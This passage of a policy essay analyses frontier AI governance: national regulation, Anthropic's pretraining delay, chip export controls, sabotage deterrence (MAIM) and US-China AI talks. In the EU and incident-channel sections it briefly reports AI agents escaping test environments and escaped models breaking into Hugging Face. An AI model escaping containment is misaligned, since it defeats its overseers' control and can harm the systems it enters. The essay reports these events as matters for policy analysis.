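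**United States.** The legislative framework that the White House published in March 2026 is not binding unless Congress passes a law. Amodei points out that state law already requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, summaries of test results, and "system cards" on each model's capabilities and risks. But the federal government has been trying to limit state regulation. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination.

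In June a Republican and a Democrat in the House published a draft bill that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. In return, it would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group complained that it did too little about advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft in September went further by imposing a legal duty of care on AI companies and letting the federal government block unsafe models. It would also override state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). At the end of November Amodei was still setting out what a federal law should contain.

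A government with the power to block models needs an agency that can tell which ones are dangerous. OpenAI has proposed strengthening the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing centre, and making it the government's main evaluator of frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) responds that the duties in OpenAI's plan have to be introduced in sequence, and that the most important ones depend on steps the plan leaves out. Congress could order audits within a month, but developing a workforce of auditors would take longer.

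**European Union.** Article 55 of the EU's AI Act sets out the duties in the table for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Next Web reported that month that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

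The Commission has yet to show how it will use these powers. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after their agents had escaped test environments. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests. The EU can bar an American company from its market, but it can't stop the company from training a model in the United States.

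**China.** The 2023 rules on generative AI require algorithm filings, security assessments and respect for "core socialist values". According to Abiri, officials dropped a general licensing requirement and an unrealistic demand for accurate AI output from the draft. The rules are about political control as well as safety and apply only to services offered to the public. On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese outlet ifeng. Until Beijing publishes the text, nobody can tell whether the new rules will cover models that companies use only internally.

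All three systems are weakest at overseeing what happens inside the companies. The American test comes before release, China's rules apply only once a service is offered to the public, and Europe's research exemption may cover the experiments that have already gone wrong. If AI speeds up its own development, much of the danger will arise before a model reaches a customer.

### Do safety rules hand the lead to a rival?

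Abiri argues that removing safety rules weakens national security, and rejects supporters' claims that deregulation produces a lasting lead, speeds up innovation and makes the country safer. On the first claim, Abiri cites a measured performance gap between American and Chinese models that fell from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months, so a country that gives up its safeguards to gain such a lead keeps the lead only briefly.

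Abiri says that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can make it easier to develop new technology. Much of the research behind this concerns environmental regulation. One review that Abiri cites, by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, found that such rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner technology. This is useful evidence that regulation doesn't always do serious damage to an industry. But it may not apply as well to AI, because a delay of a few months could erase an AI company's whole lead, while a carmaker can usually survive one.

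Abiri's third argument is that removing safeguards leaves the United States more exposed to AI's harms, even if it stays ahead in AI. Without rules, an adversary can use American models for cyberattacks and propaganda. Later, models may help small groups make biological weapons, and companies racing to build AGI may deploy systems they can't control. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, testing models for dangerous capabilities and imposing liability all reduce these risks.

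The strongest argument against strict domestic rules also starts from how quickly AI spreads. If Chinese companies can match an American model within months and publish the weights, an American safeguard protects people only for those months. A strict rule might therefore add little safety while using up part of a short lead. Even a few months can matter, as the jump between OpenAI's models in AISI's cyber test showed. Senator Ted Cruz made a simpler version of this argument in 2025, saying that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation".

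This reply holds against a rule that only delays a model, if nobody uses the delay to prepare. It fails against security requirements, which help preserve the lead, and against DNA screening, which can stop an attacker whichever model they use. Even a short delay is useful if hospitals and software companies use it to repair their systems. The reply also assumes that the rival is unregulated, but China's companies face security assessments and political censorship. They have still stayed within months of the frontier, and their main handicap has been a shortage of chips. Their record can't show what stricter rules would do, but it suggests that a country can require some checks before release and remain competitive.

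According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei argues that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions and has other ways of slowing China. Whether the lead is large enough depends on how extensive the precautions are.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic offers a test of that. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that it also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to areas such as alignment. It paused general release of new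 frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and adopted the 14-day wait before using new models in AI research.

Amodei calls a six-week pause in pretraining "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Yet the AI Futures Project's model implies that the pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

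The six-week delay is to the start of one training run, while the delay of two to three days is to the arrival of dangerous capabilities. Research continues between November and January, so the later run can use better methods. Much of a model's skill also comes from the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks such as coding and gets rewards for good results. Anthropic can keep improving that stage on its existing models.

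An example with invented numbers shows how a six-week delay can shrink to less than three days. Suppose a pretraining run starting in November would have taken 16 weeks, but improvements let a run starting six weeks later, in January, finish in 11. The January run then finishes only one week later than the November run would have. If pretraining accounts for 40 percent of progress towards dangerous capabilities and the rest continues as before, the overall delay is 0.4 × 7 days, or 2.8 days.

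Companies that want to slow down together may need to limit more than pretraining. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed shared limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes common measures but points out that this one misses everything a model learns through reinforcement learning. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that developers could also cheat by making a model look worse at predicting text without making it less dangerous. For example, a model that never used the letter Z would predict text less well but could still be extremely capable.

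The 14-day wait does more, because it affects AI's role in AI research. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid self-improvement, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer hopelessly small. He supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off, in which case the 14-day waits would add up to at most 84 days.

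The risk of losing the lead to China depends on the measure. A delay of two to three days is about 3 percent of Raschka's 93-day gap, so it can hardly give China the lead, but it also does little to postpone AI's dangers. According to Lifland, a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the automation of white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months, which is longer than the measured gap. China wouldn't necessarily gain all of that time, since its companies learn partly from American models and would have less to learn from. A wait that long would still put the lead at some risk, and to justify that risk, a government would have to believe that the wait made AI much safer.

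Counting only the days of delay may also undervalue what Anthropic did. If its staff use the six weeks to make the weights hard to steal, the delay could prevent a large loss even though dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have without it. The modelled figure also leaves out the staff who changed jobs. Outsiders could judge the delay better if Anthropic published what its security and alignment teams had achieved by January.

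One company can't do much more without losing ground to its American competitors. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of AI companies wrote that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone. According to a report summarised by Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, a pause by a single laboratory would probably accomplish little. An American law could solve part of this problem by binding every American developer at once. If Anthropic had to slow down, OpenAI would too, though Chinese companies might still gain ground.

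### Countries without a leading developer

Most countries can't control how fast frontier AI advances, but they can decide whose models to use and for what. Leicht's *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World* argues that those choices depend on what the United States and China want from AI. If both treat it mainly as a weapon, they will share their best systems only with trusted partners. A country such as Japan would then have to choose a patron, make itself hard to replace and show that it can protect the technology. If both mainly want to sell AI, a country can buy from either as long as its own industries earn enough to pay for it.

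The choice is hardest if Washington restricts its best models while Beijing gives good ones away. A country could pay for access to the American frontier or accept cheaper Chinese models that are some months behind. It might regret choosing the Chinese models if the restricted ones later became essential to its defence. This is already a practical question because, as Conner notes, outsiders don't know whether the unpublished American framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

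Buying from several suppliers reduces the risk of losing access to AI. Suppose a country has a 10 percent chance each year of losing its only AI supplier, at a cost of 50, so its expected loss is 5 a year. With a second supplier that is equally unreliable but independent, the chance of losing both is 1 percent and the expected loss is 0.5. If either supplier can do the whole job, the second is worth having as long as it costs less than 4.5 a year. Two American companies would not be independent, because one order from Washington could cut off both. An open-weight model on the country's own computers is a better backup because no foreign government can switch it off, though it still needs imported chips and may contain hidden flaws.

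A country needs its own testers to find such flaws. Britain's AISI evaluates both American and Chinese models, even though the country's largest AI laboratory belongs to an American company. Testers can download an open-weight model without permission, but they need the developer's cooperation to test a closed one properly. Small countries could share a testing institute and concentrate on what larger countries are likely to neglect, such as whether a model gives safe medical advice in their own language.

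Delaying its own use of AI doesn't protect a country from attackers abroad who use it, so even a government that is doubtful about AI should strengthen its network security now. It can use AI early for translation or routine office work, where someone can correct a mistake the same day, and wait for evidence from abroad before using it where mistakes could do serious harm. A country with few doctors may reasonably adopt medical AI sooner than a rich country, because many of its patients would otherwise get no diagnosis.

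## How should a state treat its rival's AI programme?

A government can try to slow a rival's AI programme, outsell it, deter it with threats of sabotage, or prepare to live with it. The United States has tried to both slow and outsell China's, and these two strategies often conflict. Its chip controls have probably slowed Chinese companies, though smuggled and rented chips have made up part of the loss. Threats of sabotage might stop a rival from seeking dominance, but they could also start the conflict they are meant to prevent. Preparing to live with a rival's AI does little to slow it, but helps in more possible futures than the other strategies do.

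### Denying chips

American companies design the best AI chips, and a few American, Dutch and Japanese firms make the machines that produce them. The United States can limit China's compute by controlling exports of these chips and machines. This strategy assumes that Chinese companies can't easily smuggle chips, rent them abroad or make their own, and that the United States will use the time it gains.

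The controls began on 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, restricted China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. A year later, the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) changed the performance limits and added more technologies. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to extend licensing to much of the world, and to the weights of some advanced closed models, through the bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The Trump administration never enforced the framework.

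Trump's policy changed direction several times. In April 2025 the administration banned sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and in August it allowed them again in exchange for a share of the revenue. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the much stronger H200 if the government got a 25 percent cut, CNBC reported.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) followed on 15 January. Officials had previously presumed that they would refuse a licence for such chips. They would now consider each application separately, on several conditions:

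- The seller can ship China no more than half as many of a chip as it has shipped to American customers.
- Chinese orders must not delay American ones or take factory capacity from them.
- The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment.

The first condition bases China's supply on American demand rather than on a judgement about how much compute China should have. If American customers bought a million H200s, Chinese customers could buy 500,000. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said the head of the bureau had pressed staff to approve sales faster.

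Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries. In May the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that they still needed a licence to supply Chinese-owned firms abroad, but a data centre in Malaysia that was not Chinese-owned could still have Chinese customers.

The bureau acted against such rentals on 16 November. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes the two main changes. Suppliers now need a licence for any data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "aggregate TPP", a measure of computing power. The January rule allowed chips of up to 21,000 units each, and about 570 chips at that limit would reach the threshold. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer is an American company.

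According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule on remote access to GPUs took effect on 19 November, the day Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen. Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026) notes that Trump often threatens or takes action on technology before such meetings. The Commerce Department was also under pressure at home over reports that it had ignored smuggling. The timing therefore doesn't show whether the administration had changed its strategy or wanted something to bargain with. Two days after the announcement, Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported that Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China, although it was still allowed to make those sales.

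### Did the controls work?

Large numbers of restricted chips reached China anyway. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that China obtained enough restricted Nvidia chips to use more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. That is about a million chips if each needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. By comparison, Huawei and Cambricon planned to make 1.25 million weaker chips in 2026.

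Part of the evidence comes from trade statistics. Taiwan records where it sends a server, while China records where the server was made, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia counts as trade from Taiwan to China only in China's figures. China's total for this trade is 75 times Taiwan's. The category includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell. But shipments through Indonesia and Malaysia average $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, a price that Nanos and colleagues think only AI servers could explain. They put the visible trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. This evidence is indirect, though, because an average price can't show which chips the servers contained.

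Chinese companies were nevertheless short of chips. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reports that a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips cost $2.8 million on the black market in early November. By then, Nvidia required its overseas partners to keep 51 percent of their business non-Chinese. Buyers would hardly pay smugglers such prices if they could get enough chips legally. So the controls were widely evaded but still made compute scarcer and more expensive.

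Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be without the controls. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has said DeepSeek might be a closer competitor if it had unlimited compute. That is plausible, but Anthropic benefits from restrictions on its Chinese competitors.

Critics think US export controls on chips gain time now but will leave China with a stronger chip industry later. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* cites Huawei's effort to rebuild the whole chip supply chain inside China. Supporters could be right about the early years and critics about the later ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China could import 100 units of compute a year without controls and 30 with them, and that its own factories make 20 units in the first year. Their output then grows by 20 percent a year without controls and by 60 percent with them, because Chinese companies buy more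 from domestic factories. Under the controls, China would get less new compute in each of the first four years and more from the fifth year on.

| Year | China's new compute without controls | With controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 50 |
| 2 | 124 | 62 |
| 3 | 129 | 81 |
| 4 | 135 | 112 |
| 5 | 141 | 161 |

In this example, the controls hold China back for four years and help it from the fifth year on. They make sense if the decisive events in AI happen within those first four years.

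The example assumes that China would try less hard to make chips if it could buy them, which is doubtful. A congressional investigation concluded in April 2026 that Beijing wants to control every layer of AI technology, from chips to applications (House Select Committee on China, *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling*, 2026). Beijing was subsidising chipmakers long before October 2022. If output would grow by 60 percent with or without the controls, the controls never help China.

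US controls on chipmaking machines are less likely to backfire than controls on chips. Withholding chips gives Chinese chipmakers more customers, while withholding the machines makes it harder for them to meet that demand. Selling older chips while withholding the machines might weaken China's chip industry most, though it would also give Chinese AI companies more compute straight away.

The critics are more convincing about the controls' other harms. The Cairo Review puts the damage to the chip industry at hundreds of billions of dollars and notes that China retaliated by restricting critical minerals and rare earths. The controls could also make a war over Taiwan more likely, because China has less to lose from a war that stops Taiwan's chip factories if it already can't buy their best chips.

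### Selling to the world

David Sacks wants to get the world running on American technology by selling it abroad. Programmers who learn Nvidia's software find it hard to switch, and each sale funds American research and takes a customer from Huawei. A country whose banks and hospitals depend on American systems has a reason to stay on good terms with Washington.

The plan assumes that people who buy American chips will use American models too. Chinese open-weight models weaken that assumption because they also run on American chips, so a bank in Jakarta can buy Nvidia servers and run Alibaba's Qwen on them. *Two Loops* (2026), published by the US–China commission (USCC), reports that Qwen had the largest family of models on Hugging Face in March. It describes a feedback loop in which low prices attract users, their use helps improve the models, and better models attract more users. The think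 tank CNAS (2026) warns that dependence on Chinese models would give Beijing leverage even if Beijing did nothing to create it.

American companies also use the models. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation that covered Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor (House Select Committee on China, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*, 2026). *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists customer assistance, coding and inventory among the uses. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones. State funds and subsidised compute help Chinese developers bear the losses.

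The chairmen compare this with Huawei. Congress heard in 2012 that the company's equipment was a threat, but small American carriers kept buying it, and replacing it later required a $5 billion programme. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a company that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever Beijing decides, and the chairmen say that replacing one can take months, not years. They are right that models are harder to trace than network equipment, since a developer can adapt a Chinese model, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing its origin.

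Companies that use Chinese models could still become more dependent on China for new versions. Some Chinese licences now require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. If Beijing also limited foreign access to the best Chinese models, as it has considered doing, a foreign company could keep its old version but would fall behind competitors with newer ones.

The chairmen also warn about hacking. In September an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic had withheld five months earlier. Anyone can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars of compute. The House Homeland Security Committee concludes that it is no longer safe to assume Chinese models are six months behind in cybersecurity. But a five-month gap is within the range that Britain's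 AISI had already measured, so the example is better evidence that a gap of five or six months was never safe than that the gap has shrunk.

In late September and early October, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest financial institutions, reportedly with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The chairmen call this an early warning, but a rule against using Chinese models would not have protected the banks, because the attack did not depend on the banks using one. Better network security might have protected them.

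The Record reports that the chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure and to build up American open models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a September bill with a similar purpose. A ban limited to sensitive systems seems reasonable, since the downside is small and hidden flaws there could do great harm. A good American alternative would be more useful than a general ban, because companies want cheap models they can adapt. Amazon's Ergo, the best American option so far, still trails China's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

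China could download an American open model too, and criminals could strip out its safeguards just as cheaply. A more capable model would compete better with Chinese ones, but it would also be more useful to China, criminals and anyone else who downloaded it.

The November chip rule also makes it harder to win customers in the five countries it names. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they couldn't deliver existing orders. American cloud companies can still build data centres in those countries, which preserves some American influence. But a Malaysian firm that has lost its order has a good reason to consider buying from Huawei.

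### Threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that no great power would wait quietly while a rival built superintelligence. If the rival lost control of it, everyone would be in danger, and if the rival kept control, it could dominate everyone else. Other states would therefore sabotage the project. Because each state expects this, none should try to build superintelligence. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), modelled on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear deterrence of the Cold War.

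A state could respond to a threatening project in stages:

1. Spy on the developer's messages, staff and buildings.
2. Secretly corrupt the training data or the model, or make chips fail.
3. Openly attack the computers of data centres or their power plants.
4. Bomb the data centres or power plants.
5. Threaten or attack other things the rival values.

The second stage has a precedent in Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Hendrycks and colleagues consider defence impractical because an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Spies or hackers could still get in. They believe MAIM already describes relations between the AI powers.

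A threat of sabotage has to be very reliable to deter a state from pursuing an AI project. Suppose the project costs 20 and would be worth 100 if completed. A rival has an 80 percent chance of noticing it in time, an 80 percent chance of then deciding to act, and an 80 percent chance of succeeding. The chance of sabotage is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent. The project still has an expected value of 0.49 × 100 − 20, or about 29, so the state goes ahead. To deter it, the overall chance of sabotage would have to exceed 80 percent, which requires about 93 percent at each step. Threatening further punishment would lower the required chance of sabotage, but it would also make a wider conflict more likely.

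Detecting a rival's AI project is fairly easy when it needs a huge new data centre, but harder if the breakthrough comes from better algorithms running on computers that also serve ordinary customers. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that most AI companies are easy to spy on, and that a state could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. They suggest that AI systems could inspect a rival's code and report only whether it broke the rules, though they call this speculative.

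**Red lines** are a more serious difficulty. AI takes over AI research gradually, so no single event marks the line as clearly as a nuclear explosion would. Claude's share of Anthropic's research has grown quickly, for example, but nobody has announced what share would justify an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to explain in advance what they would do at each stage, and to distinguish dangerous projects from everyday AI services, but they also list setting thresholds among the problems that have no neat technical solution. Companies in both countries openly work on self-improving AI, so either the threat doesn't deter them yet or they believe they haven't reached the point that would provoke an attack.

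A state that sabotages a rival's AI project can avoid a diplomatic crisis by disguising the attack as a bug, because large training runs often go wrong for no obvious reason. But a government that thinks it had a bug will simply try again. If it does discover sabotage, it may blame the wrong country. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that each side's willingness to sabotage should be common knowledge, so that nobody misreads an attack. This explains the motive but doesn't identify the attacker. If Russia damaged an American project, Washington might blame China precisely because it knew that China was willing. AI that makes hacking easier would add more suspects.

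**Escalation** could follow from any of these mistakes. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states limit a conflict by developing better cyberweapons, so that they don't need to use missiles, and by building data centres far from cities. They also advise states not to fortify data centres, much as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. But a cyberattack is much easier to order than a nuclear strike. Mutual assured destruction has lasted because leaders never had to carry out the threat, whereas MAIM might require repeated attacks, each with some chance of escalating. States could end up routinely sabotaging each other, as in Root's game model.

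MAIM is more useful as a description of a real danger than as a policy. A country that races openly for dominance should expect its rival to consider sabotage, and that is a good reason not to run such a project. Relying on sabotage to stop a rival would be risky until both governments had agreed on red lines and ways to check them. Hendrycks and colleagues see the stand-off as temporary and hope it would push both sides towards inspections.

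### Riding it out

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND paper by Frelinger and Mueller (2026), starts from the same fear of an all-out race but recommends almost the opposite preparation. The United States would make its AI industry and infrastructure more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow AI down. The aim is to get through the transition to AGI without a disaster and with as many options left as possible.

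The strategy draws on the Cold War. In the 1950s, American bombers stood on open runways, where a surprise attack could destroy them, so each side had reason to strike first in a crisis. Missile submarines reduced the pressure to strike first because a country could absorb an attack and still respond. For AI, resilience might mean spreading compute over many sites, storing spare power equipment and keeping secure copies of important models. A rival would be less tempted to attack if it expected to gain little.

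Hardening data centres conflicts with MAIM, which depends on them staying vulnerable. If China hopes to stop a dangerous American project by sabotage, it will see American hardening as preparation to seek dominance, and might strike before the work is finished. Washington could reduce that fear by first protecting the power grid and civilian services, since they matter to ordinary life and don't help to build superintelligence.

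Rideout assumes a country can survive its rival's lead. Nuclear deterrence supports that assumption, as Fearon argued, and the short gap between American and Chinese models means the country behind may not have to hold out for long. If AGI did bring a decisive strategic advantage, resilience would only delay defeat. A resilient power grid also wouldn't stop an American company from losing control of its own model, so the strategy also needs domestic safety rules.

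### Restraint

CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, by the political scientists Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen, goes further in questioning whether China's progress is a threat. They argue that nuclear weapons and geography already make the United States secure, so a gap in AI matters only if it grows large enough to endanger the American homeland. They therefore recommend that the country avoid distant wars, rely more on trade and diplomacy, and invest in chips, data centres, energy and supply chains.

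Lonergan and Jensen apply restraint to foreign policy, not to AI itself. They want lighter regulation so that American companies can grow faster, and they expect drones to replace some soldiers and reduce the defence budget. They are also wary of trade restrictions because China controls 98 percent of the world's gallium, a metal used in some chips, and processes 90 percent of the world's rare earths. China has already restricted critical minerals once, during a trade dispute, but later backed down.

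Their evidence clearly shows that AI matters to the economy. By one estimate, AI-related investment added 1.1 percentage points to American growth in the first half of 2025. But the evidence doesn't establish that a Chinese lead would be harmless, a claim that depends on the argument about nuclear deterrence.

Taiwan is the hardest case for restraint. Lonergan and Jensen accept that the United States can't quickly replace the chip expertise of Taiwan and a few other places. But a country that avoids military commitments may be unable to protect the factories it relies on. The lighter regulation they favour could also increase the risk of accidents, which nuclear deterrence doesn't prevent. A government could follow their foreign policy and cut military commitments abroad, but still test frontier models strictly at home.

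### Three possible futures

Which strategy works best depends on when AGI arrives and how easily other countries can copy it.

| Strategy | AGI comes soon | AGI comes late | AGI is easy to copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | Most useful, because China has had little time to replace American chips | May backfire if Chinese chipmakers have caught up | Can't stop copying, but limit how many copies China can run |
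| Selling abroad | Little time to win customers, and chips sold to China may help it catch up | Most useful, because habits and standards last for decades | Chips still sell well, but models earn less |
| MAIM | The threat matters most, but red lines and inspections aren't ready | Governments have time to agree on both | Weak, because sabotage can't recall a copied model |
| Rideout | Helps if preparations start early, but may fail against a decisive lead | Useful against ordinary attacks in the meantime | Most useful, because many states and groups will have the technology |
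| Restraint | Dangerous if AI undermines nuclear deterrence | Strong, because economic growth matters more than a short lead | Safe against a rival's lead, but not against criminals or accidents |

A government should take seriously the possibility that AGI will come soon and be easy to copy, because progress is rapid and Chinese models are only months behind. Chip controls would still have some value in that case, since a country with a tenth of the chips could run roughly a tenth as many copies of the same model. Resilience would matter more, because other states, and perhaps criminals, would have a comparable system within months. The case for MAIM would be weakest, because a state would be risking war to stop a monopoly that would soon end anyway.

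A government that doesn't know which future to expect can start with the measures it is least likely to regret. Stronger hospitals, power grids and networks are useful whichever future arrives. Controls on chipmaking machines are a reasonable second choice, because they slow China's own chip production as well as its AI companies. Limits on selling finished chips are more of a bet on AGI arriving soon. A government can lift them in a day, as Washington has shown several times, but customers who have switched to Huawei may not come back.

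## Can the two countries agree on limits while they compete?

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI's risks and to warn each other of serious incidents. Nothing they have agreed so far restricts what either country may build. The two countries could check some parts of a stronger agreement, such as a cap on the size of training runs, but only if each let the other's inspectors into data centres it considers vital to its security.

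### From Lima to Shenzhen

At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment in almost the same words, but neither defined human control or gave the other a way to check it. A president who ordered a launch because an AI system had reported an incoming attack would still formally be in control.

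In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to a new round of AI safety talks (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). They also announced a relationship of "strategic stability". Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, argues that the two governments meant different things by this, since Washington promoted deals afterward while Beijing promoted a doctrine. Liu calls the result "a mutually useful ambiguity". The AI agreements that followed are also ambiguous.

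During Xi's state visit to Washington that September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. Their official texts, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ mainly in what they call the technology. The American text uses "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred name for AI of every kind, so the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is not only about superintelligence in the usual sense. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) kept "AI".

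Neither announcement defines an incident. American officials had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it was unclear how serious an incident must be to justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

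When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the American and Chinese accounts diverged further. Trump told NBC that they had discussed SI and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). In Xinhua's official account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but the account does not mention guardrails. Xinhua's longer Chinese-language account adds that Trump wanted more cooperation on superintelligence, farm products and energy.

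Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the most specific claim the next day. He told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he also described the agreement more narrowly, as a rule that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. The broader version would require a person to take part each time a drone chose a target, while the narrower one would let a commander approve an operation and leave thousands of later decisions to machines. Neither of Xinhua's accounts mentions a military understanding, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

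It is also doubtful whether the dialogue has met since September. China's commerce ministry counted a conversation during that month's trade talks as the first round, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), and both governments promised another by the end of November. On 8 October, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry for the date, and the ministry suggested asking the department in charge, Beijing Daily reported. Bessent had expected the Shenzhen meeting to "advance" the dialogue, but that meeting lasted an hour and also covered trade, Taiwan and Iran. No official account from Shenzhen reports a separate session on AI. On 24 November, the Chinese outlet Caixin still described the next round as set for that month in its introduction to an essay by Abiri.

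All these commitments are political, and either government could withdraw at any time. Neither has announced a treaty, inspections or penalties for breaking the commitments. The armed forces have a separate channel for military crises in general, not AI in particular. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two presidents agreed in September to develop this channel faster. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) reported that American and Chinese officers met in Washington on 2 and 3 November and agreed that practical communication measures were important.

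### Agreements that need little trust

An agreement needs little trust when a country benefits from keeping its side, or loses little if the other side cheats. Agreements to warn each other of incidents come close to this. If an escaped model like those that broke into Hugging Face had reached a Chinese bank, Chinese officials might have taken it for an attack by the US government. US officials could have called within the hour to tell them which computers the model was using and that its developer was trying to stop it. If the US didn't call, China would be no worse off than without the channel, provided it didn't treat silence as proof that nothing was wrong.

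A warning requires some courage from the caller, who has to admit a failure, and some trust from the recipient, who may suspect a cover story for a deliberate attack. The recipient also has to answer the call. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, therefore want the two governments to make a habit of talking before a crisis.

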